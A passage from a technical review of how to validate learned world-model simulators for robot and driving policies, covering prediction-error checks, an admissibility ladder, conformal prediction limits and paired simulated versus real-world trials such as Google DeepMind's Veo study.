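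The results may not carry over to simulators that work on compressed images. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) cites Vakalis's audit of five networks that predict image features. The networks' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with their error on data from a policy doing its task, but only 0.027 on data from random actions. The paper also cites work on latent models whose rollouts drift back towards familiar states, so disagreement shrinks while the error grows.

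### Policies that fell in every episode

Singh built a model of ANYmal D in MuJoCo to test policies without a robot. The developers' walking policy fell in only one of 80 episodes there. Singh then trained a policy in each of three rebuilt simulators, all of which were accurate on held-out recordings. These three policies fell in every MuJoCo episode, although inside the simulators they had scored higher than a policy trained in the released network. That policy fell in 10% of its MuJoCo episodes.

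Much of this is explained by the recording, which has 10,000 rows and no falls, so the network had no examples of falling to learn from. When the same policies ran inside the simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. The policies' simulated states and commands were also about seven times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy. The three simulators had no disagreement penalty, but adding one in a five-head version trained on the same recording wasn't enough, as one policy stood still and another fell every time.

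Broader data can reduce a simulator's prediction error, but it may not be enough to produce a working policy. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared two sets of 1,000 extra robot episodes, both including failed attempts, and found that the set from a policy with more varied behaviour gave lower prediction error at every horizon. Singh trained new simulators on 6 million steps of varied MuJoCo motion, including motion from policies that fell. They predicted well but still didn't produce a walking policy. Singh attributes part of this failure to two mistakes in how the simulators were trained, so the result is weak evidence against broader data.

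### Eighteen fine-tuned copies and a trusted policy

The audit's last experiment started from the released network, which did produce walking policies. Singh trained it a little further on data from the MuJoCo model, saved 18 copies at different stages, and trained two or three policies in each. A copy failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15 for walking, on a scale where the developers' policy scores 0.94 and a robot that stands still scores 0.07.

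All 18 copies predicted the MuJoCo robot better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to ruin the network for training. Ranking the simulators by eight-step error put them partly in reverse order, with a correlation of about −0.4, and the three copies with the lowest error all failed.

The best ranking came from running the developers' policy, already known to walk, inside each simulator. Singh recorded how well the policy followed its speed commands and how much the five heads disagreed. These measures ranked the original and its 18 copies by the quality of their policies with correlations of 0.79 and 0.84. The test had also been informative earlier. One simulator trained from scratch on the 6 million steps beat the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but the developers' policy fell in 39% of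 simulated episodes there and never fell in the released network.

Singh fixed the analysis rules before training any of these policies, and the trusted-policy result was a secondary test. The primary tests were meant to show whether two other checks, the rate at which errors grow and the consistency of joint angles with joint speeds, would rank the simulators better than short-range error did, but the results were inconclusive for both. The trusted policy was also compared with eight-step error, which ranked the simulators backwards, so almost any check would have looked good in that comparison. All 19 simulators were derived from one network, so the trusted-policy test may measure only how much each copy differs from the simulator in which that policy learned to walk.

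The audit is one author's work and covers one robot with one trotting gait. It used simulated recordings and a home-built physics model, with no hardware. Singh's policies were also poorly trained, and even the best often fell. The audit therefore shows that better short-range accuracy can come with worse policies, but not how often this happens in other systems.

### Open-loop and closed-loop driving scores

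Driving researchers similarly ask whether a policy's open-loop test scores predict its closed-loop scores. Open-loop tests need less computation because they compare a planned path with a recording, while closed-loop tests simulate whole drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores for driving systems tested both ways.

The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. Across seven systems, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between this distance and the closed-loop score, but the correlation calculated from the seven pairs of scores it lists is about −0.14. Either correlation is too weak to be useful with so few systems.

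NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, instead scores a four-second plan for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Across eight systems, its combined score correlated at 0.90 with the closed-loop score. Progress alone correlated at 0.83, but the collision measure at only 0.45. The collision figure was low partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that measure. SafeDrive had the best collision score and ranked third overall in the open-loop test, but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly.

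A correlation of 0.90 across eight systems is encouraging but fragile, since the same system's score can differ by about five points between closed-loop runs. The closed-loop test was itself a conventional simulation, and its score combines safety with finishing the route. A shuttle company that mainly wants to know how often its software hits people would learn little from a ranking that depends so much on progress. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also examines policies that score well in open loop and then fail in closed loop. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* offers a test that takes more work than open loop but less than closed loop. It supplements the recorded camera views with synthetic views from places the car might have reached.

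Several misleading scores in this field reward doing nothing. In Singh's first policy experiment, two badly damaged simulators ranked third and fourth of nine because their policies stood still and never fell. An overcautious car scores well if the score doesn't penalise slowness. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *GigaWorld-1* that some scores for visual stability were higher for worse simulators, since a frozen video is perfectly stable. A simple safeguard is to score a policy that does nothing, or a simulator that predicts no change, and discard any measure on which either does well.

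### Where cheap checks did predict performance

Model accuracy has predicted policy performance in some studies. *ε-WM* (2026) compared several models, using the same planning method for each, on a task where a simulated robot's joint fails. The model with the lowest multi-step error also achieved the highest reward. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) varied how many actions its model processes at once. Lower rollout error was associated with better policies for groups of up to ten actions, but not for groups of 25, which made the policy itself harder to learn.

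That method also kept its policies to actions like those in the recordings, which may be why accuracy on recordings remained informative. Singh's failed policies had moved far from the recorded data, where no test on recordings could measure the error. This explanation doesn't cover every case. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) found no correlation between prediction error and success on two control tasks, even though a planner chose the actions and no policy was trained to exploit the model.

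A check also has to resemble how the simulator will be used. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (Raghavan and Singh, 2026; this is Amritpal Singh, not the author of the ANYmal audit) compared six programs that estimate where a simulated wheeled robot is. In use, each program regularly corrects its estimate by sighting landmarks. Error on a replayed drive that included the landmarks had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how well the robot later followed its path. The correlation was 0.77 for error after 20 steps without landmarks, and only 0.32 after 80 steps. When the 80-step test included corrections at every step, the correlation was 0.90. A long uncorrected rollout was the wrong test for these programs, but it suits a simulator in which policies train for 100 steps without correction.

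Other teams have run policies with known success rates in a simulator, usually to find out whether it is suitable for testing policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight policies, with success rates from 29% to 85% in a conventional simulator, and its world model ranked them in the same order. A second world model also followed the overall trend but underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, which would matter to a team choosing between its best candidates. *WoVR+* (2026) made a similar comparison with a real robot before training in its simulator, and the success rates for two policies on three tasks agreed closely.

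Matching success rates can hide other errors. For a shuttle, missing a stop by ten centimetres and hitting a pedestrian might each count as one failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that simulators whose success rates tracked the reference well could still produce the wrong failures or mistime them. They also often understated how much a change in the scene affected success.

### The order of checks and their cost

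This evidence supports starting with the fastest checks and using them only to reject simulators. The times below are for the small ANYmal network on Singh's 2017 laptop. Those for the second and fourth checks are calculated from the measured time per step.

| Check | Cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspect the recordings and compare the code with a reference | An engineer's time, almost no computing | Mistimed commands, data without failures |
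| 2. Measure error on held-out episodes at the horizon of use | About 7 seconds for 20 rollouts of 368 steps | Simulators that lose to a forecast of no change |
| 3. Compare ensemble disagreement with measured error at each horizon | 4.5 hours to train five heads, against under an hour for a single network | Uncertainty estimates of the wrong size |
| 4. Run trusted policies inside the simulator | About 3 minutes for 100 walks of 20 seconds, plus a record of how the policies really behave | Simulators in which a sound policy fails |
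| 5. Train several policies and test them outside the simulator | About 2 to 3 hours per policy, plus the tests | Whether the simulator produces policies that work |

Only the fifth check directly measures how well the trained agent performs in the real world. Yang calls this the gold standard for a simulator used in training, but notes that it reveals little about why a simulator failed. It also takes the most work once real hardware is involved. Ma and colleagues cite a robotics project in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work.

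The shuttle company could carry out the fourth check because it already has track data for its previous driving software. It should also run a version known to drive badly, because good software would look good even in a simulator that can't produce a crash. Singh's three rebuilt simulators would have failed this test, since policies that always fell in MuJoCo almost never fell inside them. A company building its first simulator may have no trusted policy, but it could use a simple hand-written controller that it has tested on the track. Since 20 small updates spoiled the ANYmal simulator, the company should repeat the last two checks each time it retrains the simulator, even if the prediction error has gone down.

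## Where a learned simulator's answers are valid

A simulator that works well with a trusted driving policy may still be wrong about a new one, because the new policy will take actions the old one never took. Learned simulators have the least data on unusual actions, since most of their recordings come from careful drivers and skilled demonstrators. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues call this the *action-coverage gap* in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026).

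### A lane-change log without late swerves

Suppose the shuttle company has recorded 2,000 lane changes at 50 km/h around stopped vehicles. Its careful drivers always began to steer 25 to 80 metres before the vehicle. The company trains its simulator on these recordings. A new policy then starts to swerve only 10 metres from a parked van.

The shuttle covers 10 metres in 0.72 seconds. To move a distance y sideways in time t, it needs a sideways acceleration of at least

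a = 2y / t²

To move 3 metres sideways and clear the van, the shuttle would need a lateral acceleration of 11.6 m/s². Tyres on dry asphalt, with μ = 0.8, can supply at most 7.8 m/s², so the real shuttle would hit the van. But in all 2,000 recordings, the stopped vehicle left the picture without a collision after the driver steered. The network may well generate the same ending for the late swerve. Training would then favour swerving over braking, although braking, after the usual delay of 0.2 seconds, would cut the impact speed to about 32 km/h.

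Testing the simulator on held-out lane changes would not reveal this error, because those lane changes also started early. The recordings may include parked vans passed closely at a crawl, and sharp steering at junctions, but they do not include sharp steering close to a parked van at speed. Statisticians call judging one policy from another policy's data *off-policy evaluation*. The data support this only where the two policies take similar actions in similar situations.

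Robot arms have the same problem. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Action Verifier* that a policy mainly has to learn good actions, but a world model also has to predict the results of clumsy and random ones. Recording such actions is slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe. *SAFER* (2026) notes that correcting a driving world model's errors requires experience of failures. It lets partly trained agents fail in a simulation and has an expert label every state they reach. This supplies the missing data safely, but the world model then depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces a crash.

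### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for video models that developers use to test policies. They take two principles from older engineering practice: a simulation must be accurate enough for its declared use, and its developer must declare the conditions under which the results hold. To reach a level, a simulator must first meet the requirements of every level below it.

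- **L0, generation quality.** The video looks plausible and stays stable over time. The evidence is a score for visual quality, which supports no claim about a policy.
- **L1, action-robust.** The simulated world responds to the policy's actions, and different actions lead to different videos. The evidence is a test of whether the videos follow commands. The responses may still be wrong, so a simulator in which every late swerve succeeds could pass.
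- **L2, envelope-declared.** The developer declares which conditions the training data covered and how long a rollout remains valid. Within those limits, the simulator's responses must match real behaviour, and the software must detect and refuse inputs from outside. This resembles NASA's domain of validation, except that the training data largely determine where the boundary lies.
- **L3, failure-attributable.** When a test fails at or beyond the boundary, the team can tell whether the simulator or the policy was at fault. The evidence is a set of recognisable failure signs and a procedure for separating the two causes, calibrated on real failures such as moments when a safety driver took over. Results from outside the boundary still don't count.
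- **L4, verdict-transfer-validated.** Policies that do well in the simulator also do well in reality. The evidence is a measured correlation between the two, such as the one that the WorldGym project reports for robot arms. Only at this level does a simulated result count as evidence of safety.

### Vista and Epona on 400 clips

To try out the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues tested two publicly available driving simulators, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, with 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. They gave each simulator the start of a clip and a path to follow.

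| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of commanded manoeuvres followed | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of clips ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest horizon with an average distance of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

*Fréchet Video Distance* (FVD) is the standard score for generated video. A network trained to recognise actions turns each clip into a list of numbers that describe its content and motion. For the real clips, these lists have a mean m_r and a covariance C_r, which describes how they vary. The generated clips have m_g and C_g. Then

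FVD = |m_r − m_g|² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term shows whether the two sets are similar on average, and the second whether they vary in similar ways. The formula compares whole sets, so it takes no account of which clip belongs to which command. If a simulator turned left whenever the policy steered right, and the reverse, its FVD could still be perfect.

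The other measures come from *ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024), a test suite built to fill this gap. A separate network classifies the manoeuvre in each generated clip and estimates the car's path. The manoeuvre score is the share of clips in which the classified manoeuvre matches the command. Random guessing among the eight manoeuvres would score 12.5%. The horizon in the last row is the longest time over which the average distance from the commanded path stays within half the width of a US traffic lane.

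Vista's video therefore looks better, while Epona follows commands better. Vista's lead in FVD is small, but it is much larger (51.6 against 86.1) on a variant more sensitive to faults in motion. Epona's lead in following commands is much larger than the measurement error, since the network that scores the clips correctly classifies 94% of manoeuvres in real video and estimates the path with an average error of 0.77 metres.

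Even Epona's scores would worry someone who wanted to test a shuttle. Both simulators were poor at starting and stopping, and a safety test depends heavily on braking. The shuttle needs about two seconds to stop from 50 km/h, which is longer than Vista's horizon. The 1.8-metre limit is also lenient because it applies to an average over the whole rollout. A rollout that drifts steadily and averages 1.8 metres from the path ends about 3.6 metres away, a full lane width.

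The eight manoeuvres do not include lane changes. Arai and colleagues left them out of the network used to evaluate the clips because nuScenes has too few examples, so the gap in action coverage affects the evaluation too.

A simulator can also carry out a command correctly and still get the rest of the scene wrong. When Arai and colleagues commanded one simulated car to stop behind another, the car in front stopped too. Testing a policy in that simulator would not show what happens when the policy brakes and the traffic ahead drives on.

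### How far the evidence supports the ladder

Oefinger and colleagues call the ladder an initial proposal, and they have measured only L0, L1 and one part of L2. Their horizon test compares each video with the command rather than with a real car's motion, so it doesn't show that the simulator's responses are valid. They did not test whether either simulator could detect unfamiliar inputs. L3 needs records of real failures, which are scarce, and L4 needs real trials.

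Comparing two simulators is enough to show that visual quality and how well a simulator follows commands can diverge, but not how often they do. Vista and Epona also differ in design, size and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison what causes the divergence. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the five levels are sufficient, distinct and in the right order.

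The pass mark for L1 is low. A simulator passes if it follows commands significantly more often than chance, and with 400 clips it could pass by following one command in six. Few engineers would accept that rate in a simulator used to test brakes. A company that adopted the ladder would need to set its own thresholds, as NASA's projects do.

### Visual quality and success at a task

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether world models that generate better-looking video help an agent complete a task. At each step, the agent proposes several plans, a world model generates video of each, and the agent carries out the plan whose video looks most promising. All the tasks took place in conventional simulators.

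In one task, the agent had to move around a building to identify a partly hidden object. It succeeded in 50.3% of 551 episodes without a world model and in 58.3% with Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator that takes text instructions. With Stable Video Diffusion, a model about a tenth of that size, the agent succeeded in 61.0% after the model was further trained on examples of actions and the views that followed. A sharp image helps the agent little in choosing where to go if it shows the wrong view, and across models, success rose with *controllability*, which the benchmark measures by how closely the predicted view matches what the agent would really see after the action.

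An exception to this pattern is Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that had the highest score, 64.8%, despite receiving only text and no extra training. Results for robot arms were also mixed. The best world model raised one policy's success from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 episodes, while a weaker policy improved from 24.0% to 44.7%. *WorldArena* (2026) likewise found that the commercial video models with the highest visual scores did little better on measures relevant to robots.

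### Refusing questions outside the limits

A video generator normally returns a video for any input. Ghosh, who compares learned world models with older simplified models of physical systems, proposes that in systems that must not fail, the model must either predict the result of every action within a certified tolerance or indicate that it can't. Ghosh would prefer a modestly accurate model that reliably identifies where its predictions are valid to one that is more accurate on average but fails without warning.

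The simplest way to enforce a boundary is *out-of-distribution detection*, which flags inputs unlike the training data. Ghosh describes a 1991 face-recognition system that rebuilt each picture from patterns learned from faces. If the rebuilt picture differed too much from the original, the system classified the original as not a face. A similar detector for the shuttle would need to check the picture and the action together, because the van and the turn of the wheel in the late swerve are each familiar, but their combination is not.

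A network can also learn to estimate its own reliability. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) train a video model to give the probability q that each small patch of its output is accurate to within a set tolerance. One version of the training penalty is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the patch was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. If 70% of similar patches are accurate, the average penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, so overstating confidence increases it. In tests on a real robot arm with unfamiliar scenes and actions, the method marked doubtful regions of the picture. But nobody can compute y for an action that hasn't been recorded, so the method's reliability for such actions still needs testing.

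Oefinger and colleagues also suggest using ensemble disagreement as a check. Liu and colleagues warn that such checks work best where the simulator is already accurate, and they propose an alternative. Their method takes a future that looks plausible in ordinary video, infers which action would produce it, and checks whether the world model reaches that future when given the action. A large mismatch shows where to collect data next. On nine benchmark tasks, the method halved the data the world model needed.

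### Conformal prediction and a changed policy

*Conformal prediction* turns a list of past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose the shuttle company makes 99 drives past parked vehicles, repeats each in its simulator, and records how far the simulated clearance is from the real one. If the 95th smallest error is 0.6 metres, the error on the next drive will be at most 0.6 metres with a probability of at least 95%. In general, for n past errors and a permitted failure rate α, the limit is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

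This works without assumptions about the shape of the error distribution or the design of the simulator. It requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, and 95 of those places lie within the limit.

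A new policy breaks this assumption because its drives come from a different distribution. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that every policy update breaks it again. Suppose the new policy swerves late in one drive out of ten, and the simulator is wrong by more than 0.6 metres in each of those drives. The limit then holds for only about 86% of drives, and it fails in all the dangerous ones. Even without a policy change, the 95% is an average over all drives, so predictions for a rare manoeuvre can still be poor.

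Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Reweighting.** If the new policy swerves late ten times as often as the old one, each recorded late swerve counts ten times. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such weights are hard to calculate for data with many dimensions, such as images. If the old policy never swerved late, there is nothing to reweight.
- **A wider limit.** *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* adds a margin proportional to how much the policy has changed. To set it, engineers must know how strongly other road users could react to the change, which would be difficult to establish for pedestrians.
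- **Live correction.** Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare predictions with what a robot's sensors then observe, and make the robot more cautious when the two differ. This reduced failures in simulation and on hardware. It can't help in a test that runs entirely in the simulator, because there are no real observations to compare.

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) describe how a safety check trained on real images becomes unreliable as a rollout gets longer, even if the policy stays the same, because the predicted images look less like the real ones. They therefore adjust the check as the images change. Their work included small camera-driven race cars.

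A tight limit can also make a simulator less useful, since the simulator may avoid wrong answers by refusing too many questions. Safety filters check a robot's proposed actions in a world model, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares how often three filter designs refuse actions at the same level of protection. The shuttle company should likewise publish the share of test scenarios that its simulator refused, because a high pass rate might cover only the easy scenarios.

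### A simple model with a veto

Ghosh suggests research on pairing a learned world model with a simpler model that engineers can verify. The learned model proposes an action, and the simpler one certifies it, bounds its error or vetoes it. Ghosh considers this approach more achievable in the near term than one model that does everything.

For the late swerve, the simple model could be the formula for sideways acceleration. A few lines of code could measure the shuttle's path in the generated video, calculate that the path requires 11.6 m/s², and reject the result because the tyres can supply only 7.8 m/s². An engineer can check all of that code, and the code doesn't need a recording of a late swerve.

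The veto covers only what the simple model represents. The formula does not include pedestrians, and on ice it would allow impossible manoeuvres unless someone entered the right friction value.

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) certifies a new policy as better than a reference policy only if the new one scores higher in every version of the world consistent with the evidence. If the shuttle company had no evidence about late swerves, some of those versions would have the swerve end in a crash, so a policy that depended on late swerves would probably not be certified. The paper also proves that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the ranking of two actions, so high average accuracy can't replace this check.

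### Is the gap to reality "immeasurable"?

Oefinger and colleagues argue that the gap between a generative simulator and reality is "immeasurable" because the simulator creates futures that nobody has recorded. If this were literally true, no generative simulator could reach L2 or L4 on their own ladder, because L2 requires comparisons with real behaviour and L4 requires a measured correlation.

The claim is right about one kind of question, which is what would have happened in a recorded drive if the car had acted differently, for example by braking earlier. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that real driving cannot answer this, because each drive happens only once. They used a conventional simulator, CARLA, to replay 186 scenes with a different action. Vista scored 0.38 and another model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.31, on a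 scale from 0 (the prediction left out the key event) to 1 (the prediction reproduced it). In many scenes, a car emerged from a side street only after the models' input had ended, so the input lacked the information needed to predict it. Adding evidence from the rest of the recording raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67.

Safety tests usually measure how often something happens in a type of situation, which doesn't require reproducing a particular drive exactly. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested how often simulators generated collisions, using recordings of 100 real accidents. Each simulator received a frame from about half a second before the collision and the path the car actually took. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM, a similar model, in 12%. In the other videos, the simulated car often left the path it was given, or the gap to the other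 vehicle stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished. A new model trained on both accidents and ordinary driving generated a collision in 86% of cases, but it also generated false collisions in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the same accident collection.

The researchers then ran six trials in which they drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart. At several moments, each simulator generated video of the van driving on and of the van braking, and a scoring rule picked the better option. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the rule picked braking every time with the new model's video, but only 30% of the time with Vista's. Neither model had trained on data from these trials. The van never drove into the dummy, so the trials show which choice each simulator supports, but not how accurately it predicts the impact.

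Engineers can therefore measure the gap for any situation they can record or stage often enough. The shuttle company could swerve around a foam van on a closed track, starting 25, 20, 15 and 10 metres away, and compare each run with the simulator's video. These runs wouldn't show how a nearby cyclist would react to the swerve, and the company couldn't safely stage that with a real cyclist.

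## Comparing simulated results with paired real-world trials

Engineers can check a simulator's evaluation of a policy by running the policy from matched starting conditions in the simulator and in reality. If they do this with several policies and many scenes, they learn whether the policies that do well in simulation also do well on the real machine. The top level of the admissibility ladder requires this evidence. Most such studies use robot arms, because an arm can drop an object hundreds of times without hurting anyone.

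### Running a paired trial

Suppose the shuttle company has software that pulls in at a bus stop. A run succeeds if the shuttle stops within 10 centimetres of the kerb without touching it. The company picks a scene at random from a list of approach speeds, kerb shapes and lighting conditions, sets it up on a closed track, and saves the camera images from just before the shuttle moves. The software then drives the shuttle. Next, the saved images become the simulator's first frames, and the software drives again, choosing each action based on the images the simulator generates. One person scores both runs by the same rule.

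Matching the scenes keeps chance differences in conditions from distorting the comparison. If the track runs happened to include more wet evenings than the simulated runs, the software would look worse in reality for reasons unrelated to the simulator. The company should also keep the test scenes out of the simulator's training data.

Even a perfect simulator would not agree with reality on every run. Suppose the software succeeds 80% of the time in every scene, and chance events such as a gust of wind decide the outcome. Two real runs of the same scene would then end the same way only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a perfect simulator would match a real run no more often than that. The company can estimate how much agreement to expect by running some scenes twice on the track.

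AI models that judge robot videos often give credit for near misses, so a simulator can appear to overstate a robot's success when the error comes from the judge. A team can separate the judge's errors from the simulator's by having the same judge score videos of the real runs, whose outcomes people already know.

### Three measures of agreement

The usual summary is the *Pearson correlation*, r, between real and simulated success rates across policies. It is 1 when the plotted points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relationship, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling straight line.

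The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. For n policies with real success rates R,

MMRV = (1/n) × sum over i of [largest |R_i − R_j| among the policies j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of policy i]

A policy adds no penalty if the simulator ranks it correctly against all the others. The penalty is small when the simulator swaps two nearly equal policies and large when it swaps a good one with a bad one.

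The third measure is the *mean absolute error*, the average gap between simulated and real success rates in percentage points. The table shows all three measures for two imaginary simulators and three versions of the shuttle's docking software.

| | Real | Simulator P | Simulator Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 80% | 40% | 74% |
| Version B | 70% | 35% | 76% |
| Version C | 40% | 20% | 42% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.96 |
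| MMRV | | 0 | 0.067 |
| Mean absolute error | | 32 points | 5 points |

Simulator Q ranks B above A. Their real rates differ by 0.10, so A and B each contribute 0.10, C contributes 0, and the MMRV, the average of the three contributions, is 0.067. If Q had swapped B and C instead, the MMRV would be 0.20.

Simulator P's success rates correlate perfectly with the real ones and rank the policies correctly, but each is half the real rate. This can easily happen in practice. For example, if generated kerbs tend to warp as the shuttle gets close, half of the runs that would have succeeded may fail, whichever policy is driving. An error that changes every policy's success rate by the same proportion or the same amount doesn't affect the correlation or the ranking.

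Which simulator is better depends on the decision. The company would do better with P, which ranks A first, when choosing a version for next month's track tests, but it would need Q to tell a regulator how often the shuttle docks correctly. The company could correct P by doubling its figures, but only as long as the fault affects new versions as much as it did the old ones. A version that kept further from the kerb might avoid the warping.

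### Google DeepMind's study with Veo

One of the largest studies of this kind is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, December 2025). The researchers ran more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed table-top robot. Their simulator was Veo 2, a general video generator they trained further on robot recordings. It takes the current images and the robot's planned poses and generates matching video for four cameras.

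The team began with ordinary scenes, similar to those in the training data. The robot had five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box or a snack bar into a lunch bag. The team varied the positions of the objects, the clutter, the background and the wording of the instruction, which sometimes contained typos or was in another language. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people scored it as a success or a failure.

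The simulator largely preserved the real ranking of the eight versions, and simulated success rates had a strong, roughly linear relationship with real ones. The simulated rates were lower than the real ones, as with simulator P.

The team then tested unfamiliar scenes, this time creating the simulated version first. They altered a picture of the table with an image editor, used a second version of Veo to fill in the other three camera views, and then rebuilt the edited scene on a real table as closely as they could. They made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, and a new object for the robot to handle, such as a toy jeep or a teacup.

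For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that soft toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more, and a new object the most. Real trials broadly confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06 across the kinds of change, though the simulated success rates were again too low. In the videos, the robot reached for a familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, which suggests why the new objects were hard.

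Choromanski and colleagues also compared five versions of the policy under each kind of change. Simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated for the cloth and the soft toys. With new objects, every version did badly, so there was little difference between them to predict. The simulator would therefore be least useful for choosing the version that best handles unfamiliar objects.

In the last part of the study, the team looked for dangerous behaviour. They generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, used an AI model to filter out unsuitable ones, and ran the policy in the rest. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on its way to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors. The team then staged these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

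A simulator can therefore find hazards, but these are selected examples, and the study gives no count of false alarms or of unsafe behaviour that the simulator missed. A safety engineer needs both counts, because a simulator that rarely raises false alarms could still miss half the dangers. Such a simulator would help find faults but could not show that there are none.

The paper lists several limitations. The simulator handles contact poorly, especially with small objects, and in one video an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is touching a different one. Such faults may explain some of the missing successes. Eight seconds is too short for many household jobs, and the goal is consistent video lasting a minute or more. People have to score the runs, which limits how many a team can evaluate, and generating the video is still slow.

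### Other comparisons with real robots

*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu et al., 2025) tested four well-known policies in over 1,000 real trials. It also rebuilt the scenes for three of its tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator with a model of the same robot. WorldEval's video model had an average correlation of 0.94 with real success rates and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) of 0.044. RoboTwin's figures were 0.41 and 0.261.

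The video model receives the policy network's internal representation of its upcoming action, rather than the commands sent to the robot. Compressing the actions into a set of discrete codes instead produced a correlation of −0.86 between simulated and real results, so policies that did better in real trials tended to get worse simulated scores. The internal representation may also help by revealing which policy is running. A video model that has learned to associate one policy with clumsy results could then rank that policy correctly without simulating the physics.

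Li, Zhu and colleagues also propose using the model to detect danger. When one policy raised both of the robot's arms straight up, the generated video broke up into a mosaic. This is a useful sign that the input was unlike the training data, but it doesn't show whether the movement was dangerous. The method might flag harmless new movements and miss dangerous familiar ones.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues addressed the shortage of recorded failures by altering the actions in successful recordings, for instance by making the gripper open too early. No video exists of what would have happened next, so they rewarded their model for following the altered action and obeying basic physics. Before this training, a simulated cup could hang in the air after the gripper let go, but afterwards it fell.

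Other models did noticeably worse on failed runs than on successful ones. To measure this, the team used a separate network to infer the robot's actions from each generated video and compared them with the actions the model had received. The error was 60% higher on failed runs for the best rival model and 2% higher for the team's own model.

Simulated and real results for six policies in the same 90 sessions had a correlation of 0.983 and a mean absolute error of 2.4 percentage points. The MMRV was 0.002 rather than zero only because two policies tied in simulation but differed by one success in the real trials.

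These are the best overall figures among the comparisons with real robots described here, but the test was easier than Veo's. The model received the actions that each policy had taken on the real robot, so the policy never had to react to generated images. Recorded actions can also reveal the outcome. A policy that misses a cup usually reaches for it again, and a policy that has grasped it moves towards the shelf. A model that has learned these patterns can generate the correct outcome even if it could not otherwise have predicted whether the grasp would hold.

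Averages can also hide errors in individual runs. Ma and colleagues, who developed the world model GigaWorld-1, therefore had people compare each simulated episode with the real one. Their benchmark contains 2,989 paired recordings of eight tasks. They took 324,000 short simulated segments from more than 100 teams' entries in a competition and chained them into episodes of 20 to 30 segments. Annotators gave each episode a score from 0 to 3:

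| Score | Final outcome matches reality | Video and physics convincing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 0 | no | no |

The models that evaluated policies most accurately kept following the robot's actions over a long rollout, and image sharpness mattered less. The scale gives the same score to a simulator that shows success when the real robot failed as to one that shows failure when the robot succeeded. This is a problem for safety work because only the first error would let a dangerous policy through.

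WorldGym, a project from Stanford and other institutions, takes its real-world results from earlier publications. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran WorldGym's test with three policies inside five world models. The test has 17 tasks with 10 starting images each, and it compares simulated results with each policy's published success rate on each task. Using published rates saves a lot of robot time, but it leaves no way to check whether a particular simulated run ended correctly.

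The paper calculates the correlation across the 17 tasks for each policy, and across all 51 policy-task pairs. A simulator can get a high correlation by reproducing the difference in difficulty between stacking cups and pushing a block, even if its results don't show which policy is better at either task. The same applies to Veo's 0.86, which describes how one policy responds to different changes.

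### Comparisons with another simulator

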